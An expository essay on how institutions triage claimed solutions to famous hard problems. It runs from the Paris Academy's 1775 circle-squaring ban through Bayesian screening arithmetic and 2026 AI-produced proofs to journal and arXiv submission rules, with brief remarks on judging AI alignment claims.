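# How institutions screen claims to have solved famous hard problems, and how claimed AI alignment solutions could be triaged

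## Why institutions must sort claims they cannot all check

Screening means deciding which claims get further scrutiny, without yet deciding whether they are true. Patent offices, mathematics journals, prize committees and research funders all do it, because people send them more claimed breakthroughs than their staff can check, and nearly all of these have been wrong. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris had the same problem, and on 3 May 1775 its members voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle. The notice they printed in the Academy's volume for that year also covered trisecting the angle, doubling the cube and claimed perpetual motion machines.

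The three geometrical problems come from ancient Greece, and each requires an exact construction using only a straightedge and a compass. Squaring a circle means drawing a square with the same area. Trisecting an angle means dividing any given angle into three equal parts, and doubling a cube means constructing the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given one.

### The ban of 1775

In *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, the historian Jacob (2005) found from the Academy's manuscript minutes that it had received more than 300 memoirs on circle squaring since 1686. Many came from outsiders who had no post, publication record or sponsor in the field. The paper that led to the vote came from la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans who had already received a harsh report in 1772. He claimed that π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is 256/81, or about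 3.16, and derived this by defining the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. Archimedes had proved about two thousand years earlier that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, so la Frainaye's value was wrong regardless of his reasoning.

The Academy gave four reasons for the ban. First, James Gregory and Isaac Newton had offered proofs that the "indefinite" quadrature, a general solution for any sector of a circle, was impossible, which suggested that squaring the whole circle was impossible too. Second, more than seventy years of experience had convinced the members that criticising false solutions was useless, since the authors never gave up. Third, they wanted to end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Finally, they appealed to humanity, writing that the obsession had been disastrous for several families. Jacob thinks this last point is overdone,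 since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably in defending their work.

In 1775, mathematicians had not yet shown that any of the three constructions, which *Le mouvement dans la géométrie grecque* traces from antiquity, was impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had proved in 1768 that π is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it exactly, but few people took notice. His result also did not rule out squaring the circle, because some irrational numbers, such as the square root of 2, can be constructed with a compass and straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel showed that every constructible length is a root of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients whose degree, once the equation is in its simplest form, is a power of two. Doubling the cube and trisecting a general angle both lead to equations of degree three, so both are impossible. Ferdinand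 Lindemann showed that squaring the circle is impossible in 1882, when he proved that π is not a root of any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Physicists formulated the laws that rule out perpetual motion only in the middle of the nineteenth century.

So the Academy was right on all four subjects, decades before anyone could prove it. Jacob reads the underlying motive as a near-unanimous belief among scholars that the circle could not be squared. The Academy had said so as early as 1701, while admitting that geometers do not give a verdict without a proof. In 1775 it was careful not to use the consensus as a justification.

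### Cheap to make, costly to refute

Every later institution has had to face the Academy's second reason, the useless labour. Making a claim of this sort takes little effort, but an expert has to work hard to refute it carefully. Between 1742 and 1745, the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert helped to write six negative reports on ten successive memoirs by a cleric named Ancelot, which all repeated the same mistake in slightly different forms. Afterwards d'Alembert more or less stopped trying. In 1746 he wrote on one manuscript that it was worth nothing, and in 1750 he took 87 days to produce four lines on another, when the usual delay was about ten days.

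Better work could take even longer to check. In 1751 an author named Clerget submitted a value of π that was correct to six decimal places and that he believed to be exact. His examiner, François Nicole, had to go through 24 pages of calculation and compute with sixteen significant figures to show that the value was slightly too large. Nicole's report filled four closely written folio pages. Clerget replied with a 65-page publication in which he argued that rounding had spoiled Nicole's figures and that Nicole was both judge and party to the case.

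Nicole's labour did produce useful tables of the areas of polygons inside and outside a circle. These areas give limits between which π must lie, so his colleagues could quickly reject any value outside them. This is an early refutation test, a quick check that an unsound claim is likely to fail and a sound one must pass. Nicole hoped that the circle squarers would check their own values against the tables, but most did not.

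Some members preferred to teach the claimants. The astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat took on nearly all the circle-squaring reports for more than ten years and explained the errors patiently. Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem in 1754, partly to reduce the number of false solutions, but only trained geometers could follow it. Cassini, another academician, explained the actual problem to Seguin, a lawyer from Rennes. Seguin thanked him and admitted that he had misunderstood it, but then sent in a new solution.

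The Academy was already rationing its attention. It named four or five examiners for a learned subject but never more than two for a circle squaring, and usually only one after 1745. It also "forgot" some papers, and in 1754 a third of those were about squaring the circle. One could call this a crude form of triage, which sorts claims into several routes by their promise, their urgency and the effort needed to check them. It depended heavily on who was willing to do the work. Jeaurat kept the arrangement going until other duties took him away in 1775, and Jacob connects the timing of the ban with his departure.

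A sound proof with every step written out can be quick to check, however long it took to find. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the original proof was eight pages long, mathematicians soon cut it to five, and an expert can check a proof of that length in a few hours. Vague or faulty papers take longer, because the reader must work out what the author means, find the mistake, and then perhaps defend the finding against the author. Reviewers receive both kinds mixed together, and in growing numbers, because AI systems can write mathematics far faster than people can read it. 新智元 also reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew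 three of them the next day.

### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can err by rejecting a sound claim (a false rejection) or by passing or endorsing an unsound one (a false acceptance). Stricter screening generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all claims of that kind that are sound.

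Wrongly approving a claim is more visible than wrongly rejecting one. If the Academy had approved la Frainaye's value of π, any competent geometer in Europe could have exposed the error. The Academy had much to lose, because authors regarded its approval as the best available guarantee that their work was valid. A false rejection usually goes unnoticed unless somebody else later finds the same result. An institution that judges itself by its public embarrassments will therefore gradually become stricter.

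Simon Linguet, a disbarred lawyer turned journalist, protested against the ban. He did not dispute the Academy's position as the court of science, but he compared the decision to a synod resolving to answer no more difficulties from the clergy of its own diocese. A few months before the vote, a royal notary named Dumont had complained that the Academy should at least acknowledge receipt of its correspondents' letters. These complaints came from men who were quarrelsome or had a stake in the matter, and Jacob found no scholar who objected to the ban. But their complaint about procedure did not depend on whether anybody had squared the circle. The astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly had defended the Academy in 1769. He said it must certainly listen to everyone, but if circle squarers could demand new examiners after each refusal, every member would have to take a turn before they were convinced.

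### Impossible, open and undefined targets

A blanket ban on one kind of claim causes no false rejections if no claim of that kind can be correct. The standard example is the perpetual-motion machine, which would run for ever, and usually do useful work as well, without any source of energy. Most designs break the first law of thermodynamics, under which energy can change form but cannot be created or destroyed, so no machine can keep giving out more than it takes in. Subtler designs obey that law but break the second by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning all of it into work, as would a ship that powered its engines only by cooling the sea around it. This is impossible because an engine must take heat from something hot and release some of it to something colder.

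An examiner who knows these laws can reject a machine that violates them without finding the fault in the drawings, and since 1882 mathematicians have been able to reject claims to any of the three Greek constructions in the same way. Even here a ban has a small drawback, because responding to false claims has sometimes led to useful mathematics. Christiaan Huygens published his work on measuring the circle in response to a false quadrature of 1647, and Adriaan Metius reportedly found the good approximation 355/113 while refuting another. A ban that is worded too broadly could also exclude valid work. In 1777, two years after the vote, an academician reported on a memoir about the *impossibility* of squaring the circle. Jacob supposes that the title had raised hopes of a real proof. The memoir contained speculation about round, indivisible points, but the Academy still lacked a proof of impossibility,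 and a ban on the whole subject could have kept one out.

P versus NP, by contrast, is a precise question to which nobody knows the answer. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The question is whether the two classes are the same. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but the problem was still open in late November 2026.

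A ban on papers about P versus NP would exclude a correct proof along with the wrong ones. Squaring the circle was also an open problem when the Academy banned papers on it in 1775, and the ban was later vindicated. But the Academy's evidence was a long history of failure, agreement among experts and many bad papers, and very hard problems that do have solutions accumulate all three. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Basu and Sabin report that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof on 20 November 2026, made with the help of the company's model Claude. Two months earlier, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes, mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". A journal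 that refused every paper on these two problems would have looked sensible for decades, and then would have rejected the solutions. Both solutions came from leading AI companies, not unknown correspondents, so they are little evidence of how often outsiders are right, but they are evidence against treating a problem's age as a reason to stop reading.

Alignment belongs with neither of these. It means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. This definition is good enough for conversation, but it does not settle what counts as success. It leaves open whose intentions count when developers and users want different things, how reliable the system must be, and how to test that reliability on a system more capable than any that exists. An alignment claim is a claim to have solved alignment or a named part of it,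 and it may rest on a theorem, a training method or a set of test results. Two competent referees could agree on every fact in the submission and still disagree about whether it solves the problem.

The Academy's examiners routinely wrote of weak papers that the author "does not know the state of the question". They could say this because the question had a settled state, which Cassini could explain in a letter. An office that receives alignment claims has no such settled question to refer to. It cannot reject them all as impossible, since nobody has shown that alignment is impossible and a partial result may be worth having. It also cannot simply invite solutions and wait for a correct one, because a claimant whose method fails one test can say that the test measured something else. A claim can be judged right or wrong only if it names a system, a behaviour and the conditions under which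 the behaviour should hold.

### What a patent, a paper, a prize and a grant certify

Claimants often misjudge what an institution can give them, and this was one source of the Academy's trouble. A magistrate named Rouillé de Meslay had left it money for two prizes, one on the workings of the universe and the other on navigation, especially finding longitude at sea. In 1717 a newspaper falsely reported that he had also left 10,000 livres for work on squaring the circle. About a tenth of the circle squarers went on to ask the Academy for a reward, and in 1779 one of them, Vausenville, took legal action for 150,000 livres. The belief in such prizes spread to America and persisted after the ban. In 1852 Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* noted that many Americans thought the French Academy and the British Royal Society had standing prizes for perpetual motion and circle squaring.

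Modern institutions divide the powers that these claimants ascribed to the Academy. A patent office decides whether an invention meets the legal conditions, such as being new and useful, for a temporary right to stop others from making or selling it. It does not certify that the inventor's theory is true. A journal's editors decide, usually on the advice of reviewers, whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to publish, though published papers sometimes turn out to be wrong. A prize committee decides whether an achievement satisfies the terms of the prize and who deserves the credit. A funder decides whether proposed work is promising enough to pay for, normally before there are any results to judge.

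The Riemann hypothesis shows that one of these judgements can come long before another. According to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a running digest of AI news, a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, passed its check in under 48 hours. In early December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had still not decided who should receive the money, because its rules date from before AI could prove theorems.

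## How strict to be: error rates, costs and reviewers' time

How strict a screen should be depends on the base rate, on how often the screen errs in each direction, and on what the next check costs. Suppose that a share *p* of all claims are sound, and that a screen passes a share *s* of the sound ones and a share *f* of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance *q* that a claim which passed is sound:

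q = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator is the share of claims that are sound and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. The rule is easier to use with odds, because passing the screen multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by s/f. A screen that passes 90% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones multiplies the odds by 18. Even with that screen, if only one in 2,000 of the claims submitted is sound, fewer than one in 100 of those that pass will be sound.

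A further check is worth doing when q × V is greater than C, where q is the probability that the claim is sound, V is the value of finding a sound claim, and C is the resources the check takes. V and C must be in the same unit, such as hours of reviewers' time. The rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer. If the check would miss some sound claims, q × V should be reduced in proportion, and if it would sometimes endorse unsound ones, the expected damage should be added to C. V should count only the value the institution adds, so finding a proof a month before everybody else does counts for less than finding one that nobody else would have read.

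### A worked example with invented figures

This example uses invented figures. An office receives 10,000 claims, of which 5 are sound. It screens each claim for 10 minutes, screens those that pass for 4 hours, and gives those that pass both screens a full 80-hour review. Each screen passes 90% of the sound claims it receives and 5% of the unsound ones. The right-hand column shows the same office with ten times as many claims but still only 5 sound ones. The counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

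| | 10,000 claims | 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Claims that pass the 10-minute screen | 504 | 5,004 |
| Claims that pass the 4-hour screen | 29 | 254 |
| Sound claims among these | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Chance that a claim in full review is sound | 14% | 1.6% |
| Hours on the 10-minute screen | 1,667 | 16,667 |
| Hours on the 4-hour screen | 2,017 | 20,017 |
| Hours on full review | 2,323 | 20,323 |
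| Total hours | 6,007 | 57,007 |

With 10,000 claims, the office finds about four of the five sound claims in about 6,000 hours. Reviewing every claim in full would take 800,000 hours, so the screens save more than 99% of the work and miss about one sound claim. Savings this large require both screens. The total would be about 42,000 hours with only the 10-minute screen and about 80,000 with only the 4-hour screen.

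Under the cost rule, the 80-hour review should come last. Giving it to an unscreened claim is justified only if a sound claim is worth at least 160,000 hours of reviewers' time. That threshold falls to about 9,000 hours for claims that pass the 10-minute screen, and to about 570 for claims that pass both screens.

With 100,000 claims, the office still finds about four sound ones, but finding each one now takes about 14,000 hours instead of 1,500. Full reviewers see more than 60 unsound claims for every sound one, up from about six. If the office still has only 6,000 hours and takes claims in random order, it will review roughly a tenth of them and can expect to find less than half of one sound claim. The rest will sit in the backlog, which for a claimant with a sound claim is much the same as a false rejection.

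The flooded office has to save time before the two screens, because the screens alone take nearly 37,000 hours. Suppose it tightened the later, 4-hour screen so that only 1% of unsound claims passed, but also only 60% of sound ones. This would save 16,000 hours of full review, but the number of sound claims found would drop from about 4 to 2.7, and the total time spent per sound claim found would rise to about 15,000 hours. If instead a rule about what claimants must send in kept out nine in ten unsound claims before anybody read them, the total would come back to about 6,000 hours. Even if the rule also deterred one in five sound claimants, the office would find about three sound claims, at roughly 1,800 hours each.

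### When two screens make the same mistakes

This arithmetic assumes that unsound claims that fooled the 10-minute reviewers are no more likely than others to fool the 4-hour reviewers. In practice, the same features, such as fluent prose or a well-known university's address, may mislead reviewers at both stages. If the 4-hour screen passes half of the unsound claims that survived the 10-minute one, instead of 5%, then 254 of the original 10,000 claims reach full review, as many as in the tenfold flood, and the total rises to about 24,000 hours. If the two screens make exactly the same mistakes, 504 claims reach full review and the total is about 44,000 hours, including 2,017 hours on a 4-hour screen that removes no more unsound claims.

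Shared mistakes about sound claims do a different kind of harm, because a second opinion will not recover a claim that both readers wrongly reject. If a claimant's notation puts off both readers, appealing from one to the other will not help. Shared mistakes do not increase the number of sound claims lost, however, since a claim can only be rejected once.

The two screens should therefore test different things. For instance, a first reader could use Nicole's tables of limits for π to reject any value outside the limits, however persuasive the argument for it, and a later reader could concentrate on the reasoning.

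Using AI for the first stage makes this more pressing, because an office may run one model thousands of times, with the same blind spots each time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which AI did the first screening and human experts then evaluated the results. That order makes sense if the experts look for what the AI tends to miss. Ananya (2026) gives a reason for caution in the title *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. An institution can measure these weaknesses before relying on a model. In the Ramanujan Challenge, a mathematics contest whose entrants could use AI tools, the organisers had human evaluators and three AI models grade the submissions (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026). Paired grades like these give estimates of *s* and *f*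 for each model and show whether the models fail on the same submissions.

### More submissions, and better-looking ones

The tenfold flood is hypothetical, but real volumes have risen steeply. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September 2026 it received 40,363, so monthly submissions about doubled in eight years and then again in two. That month's papers produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, and Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the growth. arXiv capped the number of papers each person could submit from 1 October, but the October total rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions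 to the artificial intelligence category, a natural place to post an alignment claim, grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap. SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

*Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) counts 4,040 new mathematics papers on arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August. Craven does not expect the supply of referees to keep up. Editors choose referees they know or whose papers they can find, and they will avoid anyone they think mass-produces AI-written papers, so the extra requests go to the same experts. Mathematicians also referee partly so that others will referee their work, but someone who can produce two papers in a day, as Craven thinks he probably could,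 will not referee papers at that rate.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used an AI model to find statements in which authors disclosed their use of AI. The share of papers that disclosed substantive use, such as constructing a proof rather than tidying the English, rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August. The true share is probably higher, since some authors do not disclose their use. These papers had 2,764 authors, 95% of whom appeared on only one or two of them, so a few prolific people cannot account for the trend.

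The best evidence on individual output is older. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. It used word patterns in abstracts to estimate when each author first wrote with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using LLMs, adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, a biology server, and 60% more on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. The study cannot show that LLMs caused all of this difference, because people who are about to write more may also be more likely to adopt them. On the other hand, the models available up to June 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026.

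The same study found that polished prose was no longer a sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's prose by sentence and word length, and recorded whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. For LLM-assisted papers, a screen that favours elaborate prose therefore has a ratio s/f below 1, so passing it makes a claim less likely to be good. One of the researchers, Mathijs de Vaan, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that evaluators now face more articles and also weaker ones "that look really good on the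 outside".

Going further and treating signs of AI writing as grounds for rejection would be a mistake. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that such writing is not simply a marker of poorer work. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of these researchers write in a second language, and a screen against AI style would harm them most. Kusumegi's team also worries that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will fall back on an author's reputation and institution. Screening this way may pass plenty of sound work from insiders, but *s* could be close to zero for outsiders.

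The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts refereed 39 AI-written solutions without knowing which system had produced which. They repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest step, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A reader with ten minutes should therefore start with the hardest step rather than a random page.

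That exercise also gives a rough estimate of how much time expert review takes. The referees met for two days. If all of them attended throughout, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. None of the solutions was longer than 12 pages, and every problem had already been solved. A long proof of a new result could easily take the 80 hours in the example.

### Base rates that move

Past failures to solve a famous problem used to be a fair guide to whether the next attempt would fail, but they became a poor guide in 2026. Besides the results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, Jin and colleagues list an unreleased OpenAI model's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which was nearly 80 years old. They also list a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude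 in July.

Even now, the base rate of sound claims may not be high for everything. Jin and colleagues found 717 records of named open problems in papers with substantive AI use, and classed 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. But they relied on what the papers' authors wrote about their own results, so an office cannot use 71% as the share of claims that are sound.

AI systems' success rates vary widely in tests with independent checking. In the First Proof round of June 2026, four AI systems together produced passing solutions to 7 of the 10 problems. In the October round, five systems solved 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The system that solved three declined to answer five, so 60% of its submitted answers were right. It would help referees to know which claimants hold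 back work they doubt.

The success rate is far lower on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, which is two successes in 340 pairings of a model with a problem. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the number of solved problems to five. A computer had checked every solution. Someone who received a solution with its check would have had little reason to care that the overall success rate was under 1%.

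A claim's base rate should therefore depend on the kind of evidence that comes with it, not on how famous the problem is. Suppose that 10 of the invented office's 10,000 claims arrive with a complete machine-checked proof, and that 4 of these are sound. The other 6 fail because the theorem the computer verified is not quite the one claimed. That leaves one sound claim among the remaining 9,990. The base rate is 40% in the first group and 0.01% in the second, so the overall rate of 0.05% describes neither. Fully reviewing only the first group would take 800 hours and find four sound claims, about as many as the entire two-stage process finds in 6,000 hours.

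Explicit counterexamples, like machine-checked proofs, deserve their own rate. The Jacobian conjecture says that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain quantity calculated from the first map's derivatives is a nonzero constant. A counterexample can be very quick to check. The reader computes that quantity to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. The reader doesn't need to know who found the counterexample or understand how they found it. This is also fairer to outsiders than judging by reputation, because anybody can send in a formula.

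Asking for such evidence moves some of the work of checking to the claimant. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a mathematician recounts a reviewer's advice to write out a claimed proof in Lean before submitting it anywhere. With AI coding agents doing most of the typing, this took months and showed exactly where the proof broke down, so no referee had to spend that time looking for the gap.

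DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise a serious objection to relying on easy verification. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and absorbing it into their other work, all of which takes human attention. They call OpenAI's October release of manuscripts, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, an act of "industrial pollution". In the cost rule, their objection mostly affects V and C. A correct proof may be worth less if nobody understands it, and understanding it takes time even after a computer has confirmed it. This matters a great deal to a journal, whose readers want to learn something, but less to an office that only needs to know whether a claim is true.

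Base rates can also shift within months, so an institution has to keep measuring its own, for instance by sending a random sample of claims to full review whether or not they passed the screens. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that 5.95% of 656 arXiv mathematics papers from before August 2026 had a counterexample serious enough that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, the figure was 1.46%, or two papers. The later sample is small, but many of his colleagues say they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which should remove some errors. The errors that survive such a check are the ones AI models tend to miss, so an office that screens with a similar model will probably miss them too.

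## Rules for accepting a submission: journals and preprint servers

In the worked example, the flooded office saved about 50,000 hours with a rule it applied before anybody read a claim. Journals and preprint servers have similar rules. Some limit how often a person may submit, and others require an established researcher to vouch for the paper or its author. An assistant who cannot follow the mathematics can enforce most of these rules, which saves experts' time but also means that the rules can stop a sound proof as easily as an unsound one.

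### Limits on repeat attempts

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computer scientists, limits how often an author may submit papers that claim to settle P versus NP or a related long-standing question in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computing problems need. An author may submit one such paper in any 24-month period to the *Journal of the ACM*, *ACM Transactions on Algorithms* and *ACM Transactions on Computation Theory* combined, unless the editor-in-chief invites another. A corrected version of a rejected paper counts as another paper. Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, quotes the rule and describes the work that led to it. As editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on Computation Theory*, he regularly handled these papers and often reviewed them himself because referees were sometimes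 hard to find.

Theory of Computing's *For authors* sets out a variant of the ACM rule that dates from 2009 or earlier. It covers only that journal, but the waiting period is 36 months. As in the ACM rule, revisions of rejected manuscripts count, and the editor-in-chief can invite exceptions. Authors must also disclose the submission history of every manuscript of this kind they have written and share any reviews they received. The editors say they are still open to a solution. They object to authors who correct the one error a referee found and send the paper back for the referees to look for the next.

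Ancelot did this to the Paris Academy, and either limit would have admitted at most two of his ten memoirs. But neither reduces the number of first attempts. Few authors in Jin and colleagues' study of AI-assisted papers were prolific, and a limit per author does little to reduce submissions when they come from so many people. It does give each author a reason to check a paper thoroughly before submitting it, because a careless submission means waiting two or three years to submit another.

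Requiring authors to disclose earlier rejections and reviews may save more work than the waiting period. An editor who has the old reviews can check first whether the author has repaired the step that an earlier referee rejected. This depends on the author's honesty, since an editor cannot easily discover an undisclosed rejection. Disclosure may also prejudice the editor against a correct new version.

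Among sound work, these limits are most likely to delay a proof that is correct only on the second try. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had a gap, which he repaired in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. Under a 24-month rule, a journal that had rejected the first version could have made the correct one wait for months. In practice any editor would have invited Wiles to resubmit. An unknown author with an equally good repair would be less likely to be invited, but could try a different journal.

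### Requiring a sponsor

The rule in Mathematical Sciences Publishers' *About submissions dealing with important open problems* is much more demanding. It applies to any paper that proves a famous conjecture, solves a famous problem in number theory or gives a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The authors must send the paper to Berkeley by post, with a signed letter from someone else who is on the mathematics faculty of a research university. The letter must be on the university's letterhead, and the signer must state that they have read the paper and certify that it is correct.

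This rule spares the publisher almost all the work, because the signer has to do a full review before an editor reads the submission. But the signer then faces the publisher's original problem, which is that an unscreened claim is rarely worth a full review. A professor who hears from a stranger has even less reason to do one, since they get little credit if the proof is right and have put their name to a mistake if it is wrong. As written, the rule does not exempt machine-checked proofs, so an outsider with a complete proof in Lean would still need the letter.

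Limiting attempts is fairer to outsiders than requiring a sponsor. Under the ACM rule, a first paper from an unknown author reaches the editors on the same terms as one from a professor. The professor still has an advantage, because colleagues may find errors at a seminar before the paper uses up an attempt. Under the sponsor rule, a professor can ask a colleague, but an outsider may never find anybody willing to read the paper. Letting authors earn an extra attempt with a sponsor's letter would do less harm than requiring a letter for the first attempt.

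### arXiv's endorsers and moderators

arXiv also uses sponsors, but it asks much less of them. People who want to post their first paper in a subject category may need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. The endorser must have written a certain number of papers in that area, counting only those posted between three months and five years ago. They should know the person or see the paper, but they do not have to read it in detail or verify it. They check that it suits the subject, and they should refuse if the author does not know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research. This may take only minutes, and one endorsement is enough.

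Until January 2026, authors with an email address from a university or research institute usually didn't need a personal endorsement to submit to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorser even if they have such an address. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was an attempt to curb fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement*, authors can be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed ownership of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted.

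The same endorsement rules now apply to newcomers at universities and to outsiders, but a doctoral student can ask their supervisor for an endorsement, as arXiv recommends. An outsider has to write to strangers, and arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of them or to ask the same one repeatedly. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional route, in which its own staff would review submissions from people without endorsers. The researcher also reports disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation, and says arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

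arXiv notes that people without an endorsement can still put their work on their own websites or submit it to journals. But some journals depend on arXiv's gate. Theory of Computing accepts only papers that are already on arXiv, though it tells authors who have difficulty with that step to contact the editors.

Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their subject (usually a doctorate), then look at each submission before it becomes public. They don't peer review the research or give authors feedback on it, but they can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or that falls short of scholarly standards in form or language. Anyone whose work arXiv has already declined or delayed can expect closer scrutiny next time.

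Moderators can also move a paper to a different category. arXiv's general mathematics category, math.GM, is officially for topics of general interest and topics that other categories do not cover. Among mathematicians, it has a reputation as the place where amateur proofs of famous conjectures end up. Moving a paper there is a form of triage. The author still gets a public, dated copy that anybody can cite. But a number theorist who reads only the number theory listings will not see the paper unless it is cross-listed there, and moderators can remove cross-listings. A sound proof could therefore be public for years without a competent reader.

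Authors can appeal, but arXiv may first require acceptance by a conventional journal, and it sometimes declines papers that journals have published. Appeal decisions are final and come without feedback, so an author whose appeal fails may never learn whether the moderators objected to the topic, the writing or the mathematics.

### arXiv's new restrictions of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv did not consider this a new rule, because these papers had never been an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected. An alignment claim that rests on a conceptual argument, without a theorem or an experiment, could easily count as a position paper. Its author would then need to have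 it accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before submitting it to arXiv.

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Examples are references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover AI-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv looks for these with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any that it misses. Normally, all co-authors who agreed to be named on the paper are responsible.

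The rule is fair in one respect, because anyone can confirm that a cited paper does not exist, whoever the author is. But it tests whether authors were careful, not whether they are correct. Someone could be banned for a sound proof with one invented reference, while a careful author can submit nonsense after deleting the traces of AI use. The ban met with scepticism, as in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools soon stop being useful, because AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

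Outsiders will find it harder than established researchers to resume posting on arXiv after a ban. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Times Higher Education that a banned author's later papers must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Sigurðsson describes a milder practice, in which arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three such papers. An established researcher might have three papers accepted in a year, while an outsider may never have had a paper accepted.

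The cap of October 2026 limits each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators could already slow down individual authors, but the cap applies to everyone. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich says a relatively small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. Jin and colleagues found that few authors were prolific, which seems to conflict with Dietterich's account. However, they looked only at mathematics papers that disclosed substantive AI use, while Dietterich was talking about low-quality papers in every field.

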